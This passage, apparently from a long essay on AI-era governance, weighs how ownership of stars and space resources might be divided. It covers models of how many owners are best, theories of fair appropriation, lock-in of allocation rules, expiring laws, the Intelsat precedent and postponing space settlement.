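| Owners | No destroyers | 1 destroyer in 100 million people | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% | 18% | practically nothing |
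| 8 billion | 50% | practically nothing | practically nothing | practically nothing |

Forethought estimates from several models of this kind that between 10,000 and a million owners would be best, and suspects the true figure is higher because the models leave out considerations such as fairness. It also thinks one person probably couldn't destroy everything alone. If other owners could reliably stop destroyers, the first column would apply and having billions of owners would do no harm. The models assume that owners differ as much as people chosen at random, so a thousand employees of one AI company would count as fewer than a thousand owners.

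Cruel owners are a different danger, since each might cause suffering only on their own property. Suppose one person in 10,000 would do so. If a single randomly chosen person owned everything, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering everywhere. If a million people owned equal shares, there would almost certainly be suffering in about one ten-thousandth of the stars. The expected amount of suffering is the same in both cases, but the second is far worse on the view that even a modest amount of terrible suffering is almost the worst thing possible.

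Many owners may also neglect something that all of them value a little. In an example from Forethought, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values copies of himself a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and doesn't value other people's copies at all. Without an agreement, each fills his galaxy with copies of himself. If they all agreed to build happy civilisations instead, there would be a million galaxies of them, which each owner would value a thousand times as much as one galaxy of his own copies. With only 500 owners, each would value the result of the agreement half as much as his own copies, so none of them would agree to it.

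Each owner would gain most, however, by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it. Forethought finds this surprisingly hard to prevent with voluntary contracts and prefers wide ownership under a government that can tax. An allocation rule could include such a tax as a levy on every claim. But a majority that can tax can also ban things that only a minority values, which would undo some of the benefit of having many moral views represented. And if people spend fixed fractions of their wealth on each kind of good, as much present behaviour suggests, cooperation would not increase spending on the shared good.

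### Who may take what nobody owns?

If one group seized every star and used them all wisely, it would still have taken something that other people had as good a claim to. This kind of objection doesn't depend on how the future turns out.

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that the earth originally belonged to everyone in common, and that a person comes to own part of it by mixing his labour with it. He added a condition, now known as the Lockean proviso, that there must be "enough, and as good" left for others. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. A first-claim rule that granted a galaxy to whoever landed one probe there would have to let a claim extend far beyond the place where the work was done.

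The proviso is also hard to satisfy once people can claim everything. If Ben takes the last free star system, he breaks the proviso because he leaves none for Cleo. But whoever took the system before that left Ben unable to take one fairly, so that claim was faulty too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first. Nozick avoids this by weakening the proviso so that a claim is fair if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. Finders keepers would easily pass that test, since nobody gets much from distant stars today.

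The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with leaving things unowned. If Ben claims a galaxy and pays Cleo a dollar a year, she is better off than before, but she would be much better off if she had claimed it and paid him the dollar, or if they had split it.

Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner start instead from the view that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, so anyone who takes more than an equal share owes the others compensation. In 1797, Thomas Paine similarly proposed taxing inherited property to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, in return for their lost share of the land. Payments like these could satisfy equal claims while leaving a few people in control of everything, so they would not necessarily bring a wider range of moral views into decisions about the stars.

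David Schmidtz has defended first owners by arguing that people often ruin land that nobody owns, and that latecomers usually inherit a richer world than the pioneers found. The first point has little force for distant stars, because nobody can reach them to overuse them.

Most people with a stake in the division don't exist yet, and their claims are hard to state because different rules would lead to different people being born. A woman born in 2500 with no share of the stars can't say that another rule would have given her one, since under that rule her parents would probably never have met. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. One reply is that everyone who comes to exist has a claim to a fair share, whether or not anyone made them worse off.

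Digital minds might start out as someone else's property, running on the owner's computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could design them to enjoy servitude and never complain, so their contentment would not show that they were treated well. Many past victims of injustice won better treatment by protesting, which neither these minds nor unborn people could do. If good treatment were cheap, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay indifferent owners to provide it, but the minds' welfare would then depend on someone being willing to pay.

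### Can anyone tell which division is better?

A sceptic can accept that owners would use the stars differently and still deny that anyone knows which division would lead to better use. Forethought estimates that between one in a million and one in four people would use most of their resources to pursue the right values. In the table, a million owners are either slightly better or much worse than 10,000, depending on the share of destroyers, and Forethought calls its range for that share a wild guess. Adding a group with unusual values is also hard to assess, because the group could trade with other owners or extort them. British officials in Madras disagreed about the effects of a land system on a province they already governed, and forecasts about other galaxies are unlikely to be more reliable.

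The objection is very hard to answer when the choice is between particular owners, or between an auction and a lottery with similar numbers of winners. It is weaker when one option looks better on most moral views. If a group needs only one system in 100 to get nearly everything it wants, giving it that system leaves everyone else with the other 99. Stopping people from creating suffering minds to carry out threats would be an improvement on almost any view. In the table, 100 owners do better than one in every column, although this assumes that owners are typical people and that the galaxies nobody else wants stay cheap.

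The objection does not weaken claims about fairness at all. Someone with no idea what people will do with the stars in a million years can still say that nobody should take them all without asking. But this is an argument about justice, and it gives no reason to expect a fairer division to produce a better distant future.

MacAskill reports that many people who work on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale have concluded that they are "clueless". He thinks people should act as though they have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He would therefore aim for viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself toward a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks viatopia would probably let many moral views flourish, which favours thousands of owners over one but doesn't settle whether ten thousand are better than ten million.

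## Is setting allocation rules an alternative to lock-in or a form of it?

If nobody knows yet what the best future looks like, whoever divides the stars has good reason to let later generations change the division. But a division that people can change may not last long enough to shape the far future. Preventing any changes would make the division last, along with any mistakes in it.

### What can be fixed

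People could lock in who owns particular resources, the rule for dividing resources, the enforcement of ownership, or the values of the owners. Locking in one of these can leave the others open to change.

Suppose an immortal dictator owns every star and never gives one up. His values may still change even though his holdings are fixed. MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay on path dependence that a dictator might reflect and change course.

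For the reverse case, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If those copies each owned different stars and traded them every day, no copy would keep its stars for long, but each star would be used for much the same purposes whichever copy owned it.

A law that gave every adult an equal share of each newly opened region would fix the rule for dividing regions, but who held the shares would still depend on who was alive. AI police that upheld whatever property law a legislature passed would fix only enforcement.

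Keeping one part of an allocation system open to change for a very long time may require fixing another part. A rule that returned every star to a common pool after a thousand years would work only if somebody was then able and willing to take the stars back. If unchangeable AIs enforced the rule, their locked-in enforcement would keep ownership of the stars open to change.

### Is permanent, wide ownership a lock-in?

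Suppose 8 billion people each receive an equal, permanent share of space that they can't sell. On the definition MacAskill adopts, whether this is a lock-in depends on how much uncertainty it removes and about what. Suppose also that before the division there was a 40 percent chance that one country would end up with nearly everything, a 40 percent chance that a few groups would, and a 20 percent chance of wide ownership. If the chances afterward are 1, 4 and 95 percent, the division has largely settled who owns space. If they are 20, 30 and 50 percent, it has settled much less. No specific figure marks the point where lock-in begins.

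*AGI and Lock-in* also defines "global value lock-in" as happening when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than seemed possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. A world with eight billion owners who kept their present disagreements would not meet that definition.

But the outcome can be fairly predictable even when owners disagree. Suppose 10 percent of people would leave their stars as nature reserves. If a million people chosen at random own equal shares and never change their minds, reserves will almost certainly cover between 9.9 and 10.1 percent of the stars. The future would be varied but very predictable. Owners have to be able to change their minds for it to stay open.

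Owners may lose the ability to change their values. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot might ensure that no evidence could weaken his faith, and communities might press their members to make themselves permanently abhor views the community condemns. Parents might design children who share their values. A rule about property would not prevent this, so ownership could stay widely spread while almost every owner's values became fixed.

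If people can sell their shares, ownership is harder to predict at first but may end up more concentrated. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* rejects the epilogue because of that prospect, although its author places the *AI 2040* scenario around the 95th to 99th percentile of how well things could be expected to go.

### Changing the odds

A rule can also influence the future by changing the odds without settling the outcome. Suppose a treaty raises the chance of wide ownership from 20 to 40 percent. Most possibilities remain open, but if wide ownership is better, the expected value of the future rises.

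The gain lasts only if something settles the question before the change in the odds fades completely. If settlers permanently divide the stars, for example, whatever remains of the 20 points at that time will last.

People who set such a rule can therefore avoid locking anything in themselves, but their influence lasts only if somebody else locks it in later. MacAskill's example of the US Constitution works this way. He thinks its liberal values might persist for an extremely long time if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the institutions that follow are based on liberal ideas and enforced by AI. The founders wrote a document that Americans can amend, and the AI would create the lock-in more than two centuries later.

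So trying to change the odds makes sense for anyone who expects a lock-in soon and can't prevent it. Someone who prevented every lock-in would also give up most hope of influencing the distant future through ownership.

### Many owners, many vetoes

Wide ownership can preserve later choice, because no single owner can decide for everybody and those who disagree keep their own resources. It can also make the division of resources very hard to change. If a new rule needs the consent of all 1,000 owners, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is about 1 in 23,000. If it needed only a simple majority, it would be almost certain to pass.

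Wide ownership keeps collective decisions open only if most owners can overrule the rest. But a majority with that power could also take a minority's stars, so no owner's title would be fully permanent. Requiring a very large majority and full compensation would protect minorities better, but it would make mistakes harder to correct.

### Temporary rules that stay

A rule that people are free to change may last because nobody manages to change it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that researchers have spent decades finding better voting methods than electing whoever gets the most votes. Hardly any major institution has adopted them, because a new method would shift the balance of power. He also expects early public discussion of space resources to set defaults for later negotiations. This suggests that even a modest, revisable rule could influence the future,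 but a default can long outlast the reasons for it, and the people who benefit from it will defend it.

MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" is a more deliberate process, in which leaders use each period of secure power to secure a longer one. He adds that their control can also widen, so that a global commitment to some minimal moral norms might lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. Early steps can have respectable reasons, as when surveillance that stops people from making bioweapons also helps a government stay in power. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control, and MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to pass it.

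The same process could make regular reviews of a rule ineffective. If every review has a 20 percent chance of changing the rule, the original has only about a 1 percent chance of surviving 20 reviews. But if the owners use the time between reviews to halve the chance of change at the next one, so that it falls to 10 percent, then 5, and so on, the original has about a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. The rule's wording is the same in both cases, but only in the second can the owners use their holdings to influence the reviews, for instance by choosing the reviewers or controlling the information they see.

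### Laws that expire

Unlike a review, an expiry date puts the burden on people who want to keep a rule rather than on those who want to change it. Thomas Jefferson preferred expiry dates. He wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use the earth and take what it produces but may not deplete it or bind their successors.

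Jefferson argued that a law should lapse once most of the adults alive when it was passed had died. He calculated from a French table of deaths that half of all adults living at any moment would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He did not think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute for automatic expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could block a repeal that most people wanted.

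He applied the principle to land that families or churches held in perpetuity. Even a holder who had paid for such land had bought something the seller had no right to sell, so compensating him would be generous but not obligatory. On this view, nobody could buy permanent ownership of a star system, because no generation would have the right to sell it.

Under Jefferson's calculation, a law would never lapse if people stopped dying, because the adults who had agreed to it would never become a minority through death. The law could instead lapse once newer adults outnumbered those who had been present at the start. That would take 35 years if the adult population grew by 2 percent a year, and would never happen if the population stayed the same size.

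In his sceptical reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison warned that most property rights would lapse along with the laws that supported them unless legislators renewed those laws in time. Violent struggles would follow between people who wanted the old distribution back and people who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the laws neared expiry, and owners would have less reason to work. He also thought people could consent to old laws by not objecting. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would lack a basis, because everyone who came of age would first have to agree to it.

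The loss of value is easy to estimate. If a property earns the same income every year and the interest rate is r, a title with n years left is worth this share of a permanent one:

share = 1 − 1/(1 + r)^n

| Years left | At 5% interest | At 0.1% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 1% |
| 19 | 60% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | practically all | 63% |

Madison's objection, though strong against a 19-year term, is weak against a century-long one. A buyer who could earn 5 percent elsewhere would pay almost as much for 100 years of a star system's income as for all of it, so the world could sell the stars for a century at a time and give up very little money. Extremely patient buyers, who are closer to the right-hand column, would mind expiry much more. They would also be well placed to oppose it, because Trammell and Patel expect them to own most of the wealth under full automation.

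Other owners would join them as the date came closer. With ten years left, making the title permanent would be worth 61 percent of the full price even at 5 percent interest, so owners could afford to spend heavily on lobbying for it. They would also be tempted to strip the property. Jefferson's condition that users leave the land intact would prevent this if somebody enforced it. Madison's point that the living owe something for improvements they inherit suggests another safeguard, making the next holder pay for what the last one built.

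Expiry has another advantage over repeal when the rules govern distant stars. News of a repeal would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, but a probe could carry an expiry rule with it. The term would have to start on arrival, or it would run out on the way. It would also need an enforcer at the destination, such as the guard AI that Forethought proposes for every probe.

MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set term, perhaps 20 years, unless they are renewed. He suggests measuring the term by computation in a world where AIs think much faster than people. A term of 20 years' worth of computing at the present rate would last about four years if computing power doubled every year.

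### Intelsat's interim agreement

The United States once accepted temporary terms for running an international organisation and lost its dominant position when they ended. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies created Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

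In return, the United States had promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, removed COMSAT as manager after a transition period and made it easier to set up separate regional systems. So the temporary terms did not become a default, even though American negotiators had tried to make them last as long as possible.

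However, some early decisions outlasted the American majority. The United States wanted control at the start partly so that it could choose satellites that would serve poor countries as well as rich ones. It got those satellites, and the 1973 treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, commits members to carrying forward the system that the interim agreement had established. A temporary owner of a star system could also make changes that outlast its title, and much worse ones, such as using up the star system's energy or filling it with minds that nobody could later rightly switch off.

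The arrangement also suited both sides because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans could accept poor terms for a few years, since they would be stronger at the next negotiation. The United States was willing to give up later influence for speed and early control. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make a similar trade over AGI if its dominance is growing.

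A growing lead would also change what the weaker countries should want. Suppose the leader could demand 60 percent of space today and 90 percent in ten years. A ten-year agreement on a 60–40 split would then be bad for everyone else, because they would have to renegotiate when they had the least bargaining power. They should prefer a permanent agreement now, or a temporary one that states in advance what happens when it ends, such as the return of all unsettled systems to common ownership. Even those terms would need an enforcer that the leader couldn't overpower.

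MacAskill's own plan for an international AGI project has to balance similar aims. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but also to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI. The monopoly would give the project's governors an unusually good opportunity to make their temporary power permanent, so the limits on that power would matter more than its expiry date.

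### Postponing settlement

The world could also wait before dividing anything. In his book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a Long Reflection, a period of collective thought before humanity transforms the universe. *For A Deep Reflection* says he did not mean it as an exact plan, and mentions the difficulty of freezing progress for a thousand years. *The most important thing we'll ever do* proposes that superintelligent AI philosophers first spend a long time on ethics, and warns against trusting whoever happens to reach space first.

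*The Case Against The Stars*, a book on the risks of astronomical suffering, argues that people should not begin colonisation until someone has demonstrated robust constraints to limit suffering. It objects to effectively irreversible steps, such as sending self-replicating probes to other stars, but leaves room for settlement within the solar system.

Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that waiting would lose very little of the universe. The loss is about one part in five billion a year, so a 10,000-year delay would lose about one part in 500,000 of what Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the affectable universe. If no other downside mattered, the wait would be worthwhile as long as it made the eventual future more than 0.0002 percent better.

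The larger expected loss comes from the risk that something goes wrong during the delay. Suppose that each year the ban had a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing into a war that ruined everyone's prospects. Over 10,000 years, the chance of collapse would be about 9.5 percent, making the expected loss nearly 50,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion. Early settlement might also protect humanity from a disaster on Earth. But *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement* (Schwartz 2020) argues that for the foreseeable future settlements will not be effective tools for long-term survival, and that science should come first. If that is right, a delay of some decades would give up little protection.

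Who gains from waiting depends on the allocation rule that follows. If the world holds an auction at the end, patient savers gain, because their wealth has had longer to grow. If it gives every person an equal share, groups with many children and people who have made copies of themselves gain. Countries that are behind gain if they can use the time to catch up. A country whose lead is temporary loses, and would have the strongest reason to launch early.

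Waiting also does little to keep the division open if a few owners take over the solar system in the meantime, because they could later outbid everyone else or stop rival launches. MacAskill would therefore restrict resource grabs near the Sun as well. His short overview, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, suggests pushing for an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty makes "seizers keepers" clearly illegal. People would give up much more under restrictions near the Sun than under a ban on interstellar probes. Forethought estimates that without space resources, industrial growth would level off at about a billionth of the level it would reach with them.

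MacAskill is fairly hopeful that rivals could keep such agreements. Power plants and factories are hard to hide, and almost no government wants its economy to double every six months. Each country could limit its construction year by year as long as the others did the same. This works when cheating brings only a small gain and rivals can respond the next year, but it works less well for a launch to another star, because one successful violation might win resources that nobody could take back.

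Somebody must also decide when the wait is over. A fixed date could arrive before people understood the choices any better. A condition, such as proof that settlers won't cause great suffering, might never be met to everyone's satisfaction, and those who had come to power during the delay could keep judging the evidence insufficient. A default date that only a large majority of countries could postpone would reduce that danger, but it would also let a minority that was ready to launch block a postponement.
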